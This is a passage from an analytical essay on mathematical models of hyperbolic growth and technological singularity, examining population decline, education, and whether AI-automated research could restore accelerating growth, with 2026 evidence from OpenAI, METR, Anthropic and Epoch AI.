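| 3 | 8 | 8 | 42 | 1,764 |

Without new technology, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. With it, output multiplies by 4, then by 9, then by 49.

The same example works in continuous time. Let A be technology, K everything else that people can accumulate, and AK output. If the economy reinvests a share s of output in each, then

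dA/dt = sAK

dK/dt = sAK

If A and K start out equal, they stay equal because they receive the same additions, and the equation for technology becomes dA/dt = sA². This is the hyperbola with B = 1. Technology is then 1/[s(t₀ − t)], and output, which is A multiplied by K, is the square of this, 1/[s²(t₀ − t)²]. Both become infinite at t₀, but output grows twice as fast. Fifty years before the singularity, technology grows by 2 percent a year and output by 4 percent.

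A and K share a singularity date even if they start at different levels. They always increase by equal amounts, so neither can become infinite alone. Roodman finds the same result in models with more inputs. He also shows that growth can accelerate even when each improvement in technology takes more effort than the last, provided the growing economy invests enough extra resources in research.

This is the best argument for using an economic curve to date a technological singularity, but it requires every important input to keep growing in response to output. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, illustrate what happens when one input stops doing so. In their equations, population growth is proportional to the square of population, and the growth rate of output is proportional to population. Output should therefore have the same singularity date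 as population. But when they fit the two curves separately to historical data, population becomes infinite in 2084 and output in 2048. Their population curve also implies an increase of about 120 million people in the next year, while the actual increase averaged 75 million a year from 2020 to 2023.

The cyberneticist Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, argues that the feedback continued in another form after birth rates fell. Better technology makes people healthier, richer and better educated, which makes each person more inventive, which improves technology further. In his view, "human potential" may have replaced population as the quantity that grows hyperbolically. The mechanism is plausible, and it resembles the account in which parents choose fewer children and more schooling. Heylighen concedes that human potential is hard to quantify and suggests looking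 for the hyperbola in productivity instead, but the leading economies' growth rates do not show it.

### A century and a half of steady growth

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compares two trends that lead to very different forecasts. Annual growth in gross world product took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, then only a few hundred to reach 3 percent. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent within a few decades. But income per head in the United States, which he uses to represent the leading economies, has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration.

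Davidson explains both trends by the feedback between people and ideas, which lasted until the demographic transition broke the connection between output and population around 1880. Capital and technology continued to grow, but their combined feedback was too weak to keep growth accelerating. Davidson thinks AI could restore the connection by doing the work that additional people would have done.

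Roodman considers steady growth harder to explain than acceleration. Economic models usually produce a constant growth rate only because economists assume constant growth in technology or population. He adds that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, so steady population growth cannot explain steady income growth. The rising share of people in research may have offset this decline, as it does in Jones's accounts. If so, the steadiness of income growth is partly a coincidence, but that is not evidence of an underlying hyperbolic trend.

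World output can also grow faster than the leading economies because poorer countries are catching up. Suppose that half of world output comes from countries at the frontier, growing by 2 percent a year, and half from countries growing by 6 percent as they adopt existing methods. World output then grows by 4 percent, even though the best available technology improves no faster than before. A curve fitted to world output would therefore overstate the pace of invention, because it includes growth from the spread of existing technology.

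Extra machines and workers can raise output too. With the usual share of one third for capital and two thirds for labour,

growth of output = growth of technology + ⅓ × growth of capital + ⅔ × growth of labour

If output grows by 4 percent, capital by 6 percent and labour by 1.5 percent, technology accounts for only 1 percentage point of the growth in output. This method understates technology's contribution when firms buy machines because technology has improved, but it shows why output and technology can grow at very different rates.

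Output statistics can also miss technological progress. To separate real growth from inflation, statisticians compare the prices of the same goods in different years, but a new good has no earlier price. If a ten-dollar medicine cures a previously incurable disease, measured output rises by the ten dollars each patient spends, not by what the cure is worth to them. The GWP series AI Impacts used leaves out gains from a greater variety of goods. These omissions would hide an acceleration only if they had grown over time, and statistics from the age of railways and the first antibiotics had the same problem.

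### What direct measures of technology show

If output is an unreliable guide, measuring technology itself is a better test. *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2020) attempts this for the period since 40,000 BCE. It divides history into four systems of production, from hunting and gathering to one based on science and computers, and each system into six phases. It treats shorter phases as a sign of faster technological change, rather than counting inventions.

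*The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (2022), an expanded version, fits a hyperbola to the phases up to 1995 and puts the singularity in 2018. The last completed phase, from 1955 to 1995, lasted 40 years and the one before it lasted 26, so change had already slowed on this measure. Grinin and his co-authors then add forecasts for later phases, which they expect to become shorter, and the date moves to 2106. The forecasts assume that each system divides into phases in roughly the same proportions as earlier systems. Because adding these forecasts moves the date by 88 years, the method provides little evidence about when a singularity will occur.

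Grinin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the speed of technological change and world population. They take this as evidence that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. But any two series that rise over 40,000 years will correlate strongly, and modern growth in schooling and research would also strengthen the correlation.

Bellina and colleagues point out that such lists are also hard to compare with population because the population hyperbola describes the number of people, while the milestone hyperbola describes how fast milestones occur. The total number of milestones grows much more slowly. On the curve fitted to the phases up to 1995, only about seven new phases begin between 100 years and one year before the singularity, while a population following a hyperbola with B = 1 would grow a hundredfold. Technology would follow the same kind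 of curve only if each phase multiplied it by a similar amount, which cannot be inferred from the dates.

However, Grinin and colleagues cite a database of inventions, compiled by Bunch and Hellemans, that suggests invention slowed after the 1960s. Counts from such a database also depend on what its compilers consider important, but they do not require dividing history into phases.

Patents provide a larger and more systematic record. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially after that. Patent officials label each invention with codes for the technologies it combines, and the number of different codes grew linearly until 1980. The shape of the growth curve therefore depends on whether one counts inventions or the kinds of technology they use, and neither series has a singularity date. Patents are also an imperfect measure,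 because firms may file more of them for legal or commercial reasons and a trivial patent counts as much as an important one.

The cost of computing has fallen exponentially. Heylighen gives the usual version of Moore's law, in which microprocessor speed doubles every 18 months while the price halves. If the cost of a calculation falls by a constant percentage each year, the number of calculations per dollar also rises by a constant percentage, so the curve is exponential either way. This makes it more reliable than measures that become hyperbolic only when inverted. However, Grinin and colleagues cite other researchers who describe long-run technological progress as faster than exponential, or as one or more S-shaped curves that level off.

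Heylighen's example of faster-than-exponential growth is the speed of long-distance communication. He estimates 0.03 bits per second for a letter that takes a month to arrive on horseback, 3 for the telegraph, 300 for computer connections in the 1960s and billions for fibre-optic cables. But a courier carrying a thousand letters would raise the first figure to 30 bits per second, ten times the figure for the telegraph, even though a telegram arrived far sooner. Communication has improved enormously since then, but the shape of the curve depends on whether one measures the amount of information sent or how long it takes to arrive.

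| Measure | Shape of the curve | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of technological phases | hyperbolic | 2018, or 2106 with forecasts |
| US patents | exponential since the late 19th century | none |
| US technology codes | linear until 1980 | none |
| Cost of computing | exponential | none |
| Speed of communication | faster than exponential on Heylighen's figures | none fitted |
| Income per head in leading economies | exponential for about 150 years | none |

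Only one measure in the table has a fitted hyperbola, and it depends on the choice of historical phases. The measures based on patents, prices or incomes give no singularity date, which is strong evidence against taking a date from the GWP curve and applying it to technology in general.

### Can inventions multiply without more people?

Technology could still accelerate if each invention became an ingredient for others. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, build a model on this idea. People modify existing goods or combine them, as when they put an internal combustion engine on a glider to make an aeroplane. A small, fixed fraction of the possible combinations produces something useful:

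new goods = P × (α₁ × single goods + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × groups of three + α₄ × groups of four)

P is the overall chance of success, and the α terms make larger combinations less likely to work. Ten goods form 45 pairs and 210 groups of four, while twenty goods form 190 pairs and 4,845 groups of four. The number of possible inventions therefore grows much faster than the number of goods. With few goods to combine, little seems to happen for thousands of years, and then the number of new goods rises suddenly.

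If only pairs of existing goods are combined, the number of new goods is roughly proportional to the square of the existing number, which in continuous time gives a hyperbola with B = 1. Combining larger groups makes growth accelerate even more. Population has no effect on invention in this model; Koppl and colleagues take it from historical records and use it only to calculate output. They conclude that an industrial revolution was bound to happen eventually, and that it began in England largely by accident.

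The model shows that slow change can give way to sudden acceleration after a long period, even without population growth. It is less convincing as an explanation of invention, because somebody has to try the combinations. A million components form about 500 billion pairs, and one person testing a pair every second would need almost 16,000 years to test them all. If people can test only a small fraction of the combinations, progress depends on the number of researchers and how well they choose which combinations to try.

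Modern evidence also contradicts a simple combinatorial explosion. The pairs-only version corresponds to φ = 2 in the idea production function, where a constant number of researchers would produce ever faster percentage growth. Bloom, Jones and their co-authors instead measured a fall in American research productivity, and Kremer ruled out high values of φ for a similar reason.

Bellina and colleagues show how combinations can produce exponential growth instead. In their model of patents, inventors combine technology codes, but new patents do not automatically create new codes. Patents grow exponentially while the number of codes rises linearly. Their fitted curve implies about 821 new patents for each new code by 2020. In a combinatorial model, inventions explode only when they quickly become components of further inventions, and most patents apparently do not.

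The model's forecast is also less extreme when inventions arrive in separate steps. Bellina and colleagues apply a continuous version to Modis's milestones and get a singularity around 2058. The step-by-step version puts the next milestones in 2045 and 2065, so the second comes after the date when the continuous curve becomes infinite.

### Testing for an economic singularity

If technology were about to transform the whole economy, signs of it should eventually appear in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in the United States in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) and concluded that a singularity was not near. In his model, information capital (computers, software and similar equipment) improves much faster than the workers who use it.

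The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace labour with this capital. If replacement is difficult, cheap computers become a smaller part of total costs, and the slow-growing supply of labour limits economic growth. If replacement is easy enough, computers take over more of production and help produce more computers. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year while the number of workers stays constant. Economic growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

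Nordhaus uses "singularity" for a period when growth exceeds 20 percent a year. In his model the growth rate keeps rising, but output is finite at every date, so there is no mathematical singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives one from a model in which firms accumulate both capital and data. Data bring diminishing returns but do not wear out, and together with capital they make output infinite in finite time.

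Fast progress in computing could also speed up growth if people spent more and more of their income on the goods that improve fastest. Nordhaus checked American spending since 1929 and found a slight tendency for people to spend a smaller share of their income on goods that became much cheaper, which reduced overall growth by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. Exponential or even hyperbolic improvement in one technology can therefore have a limited effect on the whole economy.

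Nordhaus then applied six tests to production. The Transformation Tracker, described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, uses twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's tests. The table's last column shows its July 2026 ratings.

| Expected sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labour with capital | unclear | not included |
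| Productivity growth speeds up | no | neutral |
| Capital receives a larger share of income | yes, slowly | strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | no | not included |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | yes, slowly | mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | no | not included |

Nordhaus estimated that growth would exceed 20 percent once capital received about 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising at the rate it had since 2000, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become equally dominant. These simple extrapolations have the same weakness as other forecasts that extend a trend.

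Stanford's researchers left out the ratio of capital to output because they were unsure which way it should move. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but they think advanced machines could eventually make each unit of capital produce more. His negative result on the capital-output ratio is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Output and productivity grew at close to their usual rates, and the strongest signs were in capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. But the method compares recent figures with their 2010 levels, so a share can be rated "strong" for continuing an old upward trend without speeding up.

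These tests are better at detecting an economic transformation than at predicting one. Productivity statistics will change only after firms have adopted new technology on a large scale, so AI could improve rapidly for years while the indicators remained neutral.

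## What could replace population growth as the source of acceleration?

The United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s, and technological progress after that depends partly on whether population levels off or keeps shrinking. A constant population would keep adding ideas, but one that shrinks by a fixed percentage every year would add fewer each year, and the total number it ever produces may be limited.

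### How far can a shrinking population get?

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, calculated where technology would end up. In the simplest version of his model, technology's growth rate is proportional to population. If population falls at the rate η and technology now grows at the rate g, then

final technology = today's technology × e^(g/η)

If both rates are 1 percent a year, technology stops rising at about 2.7 times today's level. Income per head levels off with it, while the population keeps falling towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

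The ceiling is lower if ideas get harder to find. With λ and φ as in the idea production function,

final technology = today's technology × [1 + (1−φ)g/(λη)]^(1/(1−φ))

Jones takes λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3 from the case studies by Bloom and colleagues. The formula then gives the cube root of 4, so technology would eventually be only 59 percent better than it is today. A second pair of values that fits the same studies, λ = 3/4 and 1 − φ = 2, gives 91 percent. Half of the improvement would come within about 50 to 75 years. (The paper gives 85 to 133 years, but its formula yields those figures for a population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year.)

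Jones also let parents in his model choose how many children to have. These parents do not consider the ideas that their children might add for everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this with subsidies, but only if it acted in time. Once technology grew by less than about 0.1 percent a year, existing knowledge would be so large relative to the population that another child's ideas would add little. Even the best policy would then let the population shrink.

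These results require birth rates to stay low for centuries, and Jones presents them as a possibility rather than a forecast. His model leaves out schooling and assumes people never lose knowledge. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would fall.

In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that low birth rates are likely to last. They told Misra, in *‘Depopulation would mean fewer people contributing to advancement of knowledge’*, that two thirds of people already live in countries where birth rates are too low to keep the population stable. Birth rates in Japan and Italy fell well below the replacement level and have not returned to it, despite government efforts. Immigration can slow population decline in one country but not in the world as a whole.

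Geruso's main example is a world with 1.6 children for every two adults, the current American rate. Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways from "After the Spike"* (2025) reports his conclusion that such a world would lose two thirds of its people every century, or about 1.1 percent a year. The decline is somewhat slower if each generation is four fifths the size of the last and generations are thirty years apart. Population then falls by about half per century, or 0.7 percent a year. A decline of 1 percent a year is between these two estimates.

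Geruso and Spears expect that fewer people would contribute ideas and that smaller markets would give companies less reason to pay the fixed cost of developing something new. "A larger future is a future with more total innovators," they write in a passage quoted by Reason. That is true if the same proportion of people become innovators, but that proportion could change a great deal.

Depopulation would also come too late to affect forecasts for the next few decades. Geruso said that AI will change "the next year, the next decade", when the population will still be growing.

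### How much room does education have left?

Research effort per person is the share of people in research multiplied by their average effectiveness. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year halves in 69 years, so total effort stays constant if effort per person doubles over the same period.

However, steady technological progress requires growing research effort. With Jones's value of one third for λ/(1−φ), research effort must grow by 3 percent a year for technology to grow by 1 percent a year in the long run. Because the population is shrinking, effort per person must grow by about 4 percent a year, doubling every 17 years.

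| Total rise in research effort per person | Years it can keep total research effort constant | Years it can keep technology growing by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 69 | 17 |
| Fourfold | 139 | 35 |
| Tenfold | 230 | 58 |

In the middle column, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. With λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3, growth that starts at 1 percent a year falls to about 0.3 percent after 69 years.

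A fourfold rise is possible under generous assumptions. Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's people. Suppose that the rest of the world has a quarter as much research effort per person. If it caught up, the world average would rise 2.8-fold. If better schools then taught every researcher the equivalent of three extra years, and each year made a researcher 7 percent more productive, effectiveness would rise by about a fifth. If the share of people in research also rose by a fifth everywhere, the total would be

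2.8 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 4

The first number contributes most and is the least certain. If poorer countries already have half as much research effort per person as rich ones, the same steps give a 2.5-fold rise. The calculation also assumes that extra researchers are as good as existing ones and don't duplicate their work. Jones expects diminishing returns on both education and research, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress*. As the share of people in research rises, each additional researcher is likely to contribute less.

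For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights a more hopeful theme in Jones's work, the search for "new Einsteins" in China and India and among women whom earlier barriers kept out of research. The studies of lost talent suggest that such people exist but don't show how many there are.

Jones's formula for a shrinking population can also include a one-off rise in effort per person. If effort doubled tomorrow and the share and effectiveness of researchers then stayed constant, technology would end 91 percent above today's level instead of 59 percent. If effort quadrupled, it would end 135 percent above. Education can therefore postpone stagnation for decades, which is as far ahead as most technology forecasts look. But schooling and the research share both have limits, so education cannot produce hyperbolic growth for long.

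### Can money buy researchers again?

Jones names artificial intelligence as one way progress could continue despite a shrinking population. To keep technology growing by 1 percent a year in the example above, AI would have to add only about 4 percent a year to research effort. Accelerating growth requires much more, because better technology must itself produce extra researchers.

In *1960*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex post, Scott Alexander argues, as Davidson later did, that AI could meet this requirement. Extra output once fed more people, who made more discoveries. Factories later turned it into tractors, but "tractors can't invent things". If AI systems can do research, money can buy researchers again, even if each system is not much smarter than a person. Alexander credits most of the post's good ideas to Paul Christiano.

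Whether this leads to explosive growth depends on how strong the new feedback is. Suppose that AI does all research and that society spends a fixed share of output Y on it, so research effort is proportional to Y. Ordinary production still needs human workers, whose number is constant, and machines K:

Y = A K^α

If people invest a fixed share of output in machines, K grows roughly in step with Y. Output is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and so is research effort. Putting this into the idea production function makes technology's growth rate proportional to A^B, where

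B = λ/(1−α) − (1−φ)

Growth is explosive if B is positive, which is the same as

λ/(1−φ) > 1 − α

Here 1 − α is the share of output that goes to human workers, about two thirds. Jones estimates λ/(1−φ) at about one third, so the condition fails. Automating research alone would speed up progress for a while but would not make it accelerate indefinitely. Under Jones's estimate, indefinite acceleration would also require machines to take over enough other work to reduce the workers' share below one third.

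Kremer's model of farming societies has the same condition, with people in place of machines and land in place of workers. In both, growth accelerates only if the input that cannot grow has a small enough share of output. Land's share was at most about a third in Kremer's account, whereas human workers' share is now twice that. Growth could therefore accelerate more easily when extra output supported more people than it can today, even if extra output now funds more AI researchers.

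The model of Le Van and colleagues confirms where the threshold lies. In their model, a share of output pays for research, so existing knowledge helps research indirectly by raising output, even if it also makes new discoveries harder. In the notation used here, their formula for long-run growth contains the difference (1−φ)(1−α) − λ. Faster population growth raises the long-run growth of technology only if this difference is positive, that is, if the feedback through output is too weak to cause explosive growth.

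AI could also multiply researchers without waiting for the economy to grow. Better software lets the same computer chips run more copies of an AI system, or run each copy faster. If A is the efficiency of AI software and research effort is proportional to A, then B = λ − (1−φ), and growth explodes if

λ/(1−φ) > 1

The table shows what happens if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and λ is 1.

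| How fast ideas get harder to find | Years for each doubling of efficiency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (1 − φ = 0.5) | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 … | infinite efficiency after 3.4 years |
| In step with efficiency (1 − φ = 1) | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | steady exponential growth |
| Quickly (1 − φ = 2) | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | slower and slower progress |

Jones's average for the American economy is a poor guide here because this feedback takes place within a single technology. He estimates that λ/(1−φ) is 5 for computer chips and about 0.15 for corn and soybeans. The same supply of AI researchers could therefore cause explosive growth in one field and barely affect another. In AI software, even a value above 1 does not imply infinite progress, since there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do.

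### What could slow AI research down?

Automating most of a researcher's work is not enough if the rest still takes time. Suppose that people must do a share m of the work themselves and AI speeds up the rest by a factor of s:

overall speed-up = 1 / [m + (1−m)/s]

If people do 20 percent of the research and AI does the rest ten times as fast, research becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only five times as fast. "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, where essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth however fast everything else improves.

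Alexander made a similar distinction when a reader of Slate Star Codex suggested that AI would help researchers long before it replaced them. He agreed, but doubted that this help would restore hyperbolic growth, because even if one AI assistant doubles a researcher's progress, a second one will not triple it. Money can buy unlimited research only if additional AI systems can work without additional people.

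AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Here labour includes both people and AI. Ten times as much labour with the same computing power makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. If chips for experiments are scarce, λ in the condition for a software explosion falls from 1 to 0.55, so 1 − φ must be below 0.55 instead of below 1. Running more AI researchers may even leave fewer chips for experiments. The exponents are assumptions, but having more ideas does little for a laboratory that can't test them.

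Both limits can ease, since companies can automate manual tasks one after another and a growing economy can build more chips. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the main objections to explosive growth from AI in 2023 and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was not justified. That still seems right, because the outcome depends on how quickly these limits ease compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find.

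### More copies or better ones?

The dispute over headcount and education returns in a new form, because AI research effort has the same three factors as human research effort:

AI research effort = number of copies × share doing research × effectiveness of each copy

With enough chips, a company can increase the number of copies of an AI system within hours, but the effect depends on what the copies can do. Suppose a system completes a certain kind of task a quarter of the time. Ten copies have a 94 percent chance of at least one success if their attempts are independent, but they are no better than one copy if they all fail for the same reason. Someone also has to work out which attempt succeeded, so extra copies help most where results are easy to check. Many copies of the same system may also duplicate one another's work more than a group of people would.

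The main reason to expect a ceiling on human capital is that each generation of people has to learn everything again. That reason doesn't apply to AI, because a company can train a system once and copy everything it has learned. Better training makes every copy more effective at once, and the next system can build on it.

AI may not improve without limit, because training, like schooling, may bring smaller and smaller gains. But a forecast based only on the number of AI copies would make the same mistake as one based only on the number of people, and the error could be larger because the effectiveness of AI systems changes much faster than that of people.

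### Knowledge, people and AI in one equation

Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, puts population and AI into a single model of knowledge. Its main equation is

dv/dt = av²(1 − bv) − cv

where v is the amount of new knowledge produced each year. The first part, av², represents knowledge that helps to create more knowledge. On its own, it would make v grow hyperbolically. The constant b represents shortages of energy, materials and money, as well as environmental damage, and it prevents v from rising above 1/b. The constant c represents knowledge that people lose, forget or can't find among false and outdated information.

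If 4bc is greater than a, these obstacles eventually reduce the production of knowledge to zero. If 4bc is less than a, production rises to a plateau, provided it starts above a certain minimum.

Population enters through

v = wN

where N is the number of people and w is the knowledge each of them produces a year. If w is constant, knowledge production and population must rise and fall together. This suits a Malthusian society, but not one in which richer people have fewer children. If w can change, the equation allows either factor to replace the other.

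Dolgonosov expects AI to raise all three constants. It would raise a by helping people use existing knowledge, but it would also raise b through its demand for energy and c by producing unreliable information. He thinks checking new ideas will become the main bottleneck until AI takes over that work too. He also expects heat from computing to become a limit before energy supply does.

He fitted the model to international patent applications, which levelled off at around 300,000 a year in about 2020. With his values for a and for the starting rate in 1900, hyperbolic growth would have reached infinity in 1980 if there were no obstacles, but the obstacles turn it into a plateau.

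The curve matches the data well from 1998 onwards, but that is a short, simple stretch of data for a model with so many constants. The model's growth also depends on an assumed starting rate of 15,000 applications in 1900, although the records begin only in 1978. With the same constants, a starting rate below about 12,500 would have made the production of knowledge collapse.

Dolgonosov attributes the plateau to pre-AI technology and expects patent applications to rise again as engineers adopt AI. This expectation does not come from the model, which uses no data on how much AI changes each constant. He accepts that such data do not exist yet. Knowledge production will grow faster and reach a higher plateau if *a* rises most, but it will fall if *b* and *c* rise enough. The equation usefully lists what AI would have to overcome, but it can't predict whether AI will do so.

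### What do the 2026 figures show?

Research inputs, AI capabilities and technology in general can each accelerate without the others. The evidence is strongest for research inputs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and using AI agents throughout the day. It also announces that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

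OpenAI expected its overall progress to lag behind these measures, since research has many other bottlenecks. Another of the company's figures, 3.1 workdays of work by agents, measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Spending also measures inputs. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers use AI agents that cost $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

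The company's November follow-up contains better evidence about ability. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. AI's ability to do research is improving rapidly, but researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the figure does not describe all research. If AI instantly completed 46 percent of the work in every project and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be less than twice as fast.

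Success also varied by task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the chances of success were independent, an agent would complete both about 20 percent of the time. The weakest step can therefore limit a project even when average performance is good.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* measures AI ability more generally, using an index that combines many tests into one score. The best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI can complete, and growth in that length sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

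This shows that AI ability accelerated, but not that it followed a hyperbola. The trend is two straight lines with a single jump in speed between them, whereas a hyperbola requires the speed to keep rising. The timing suggests that a new training method caused the jump, which could have happened without AI doing research. The size of the acceleration also depends on how the index converts test results into points, and the two measures may share some errors.

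METR looked more directly for feedback from AI to AI research in a study of the AI company Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

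This is the best evidence that the feedback has started, but outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli reports METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, but disagrees about the role of computing power and argues that AI's share was below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their additional experiments, which also speeds up progress. In the formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, doubling both doubles the rate of progress, and computing power accounts for 45 percent of the increase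 on a logarithmic scale.

This changes what the progress is attributed to, but it does not rule out feedback. If better AI leads companies to buy more chips, the chips are part of the loop. But the loop depends on how quickly companies can afford and obtain them, so it resembles feedback through output more than feedback through software alone.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than additional computing power to the recent growth in AI ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Ideas are therefore improving the technology, and a count of chips would miss much of the progress. But this contribution could be large and steady without accelerating, and its size does not show whether people or AI systems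 found the algorithms. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Tadepalli's emphasis on experiments.

None of these figures measures technology outside AI. OpenAI and METR studied research inside AI companies, and Epoch AI measured the abilities of AI systems. Broader measures had not yet shown an acceleration. Stanford's economic indicators showed productivity growing at close to its usual rate in July 2026, and the patent applications that Dolgonosov studied had been roughly flat since about 2020. Both measures respond slowly, so they would probably change little in the first years of a real acceleration.
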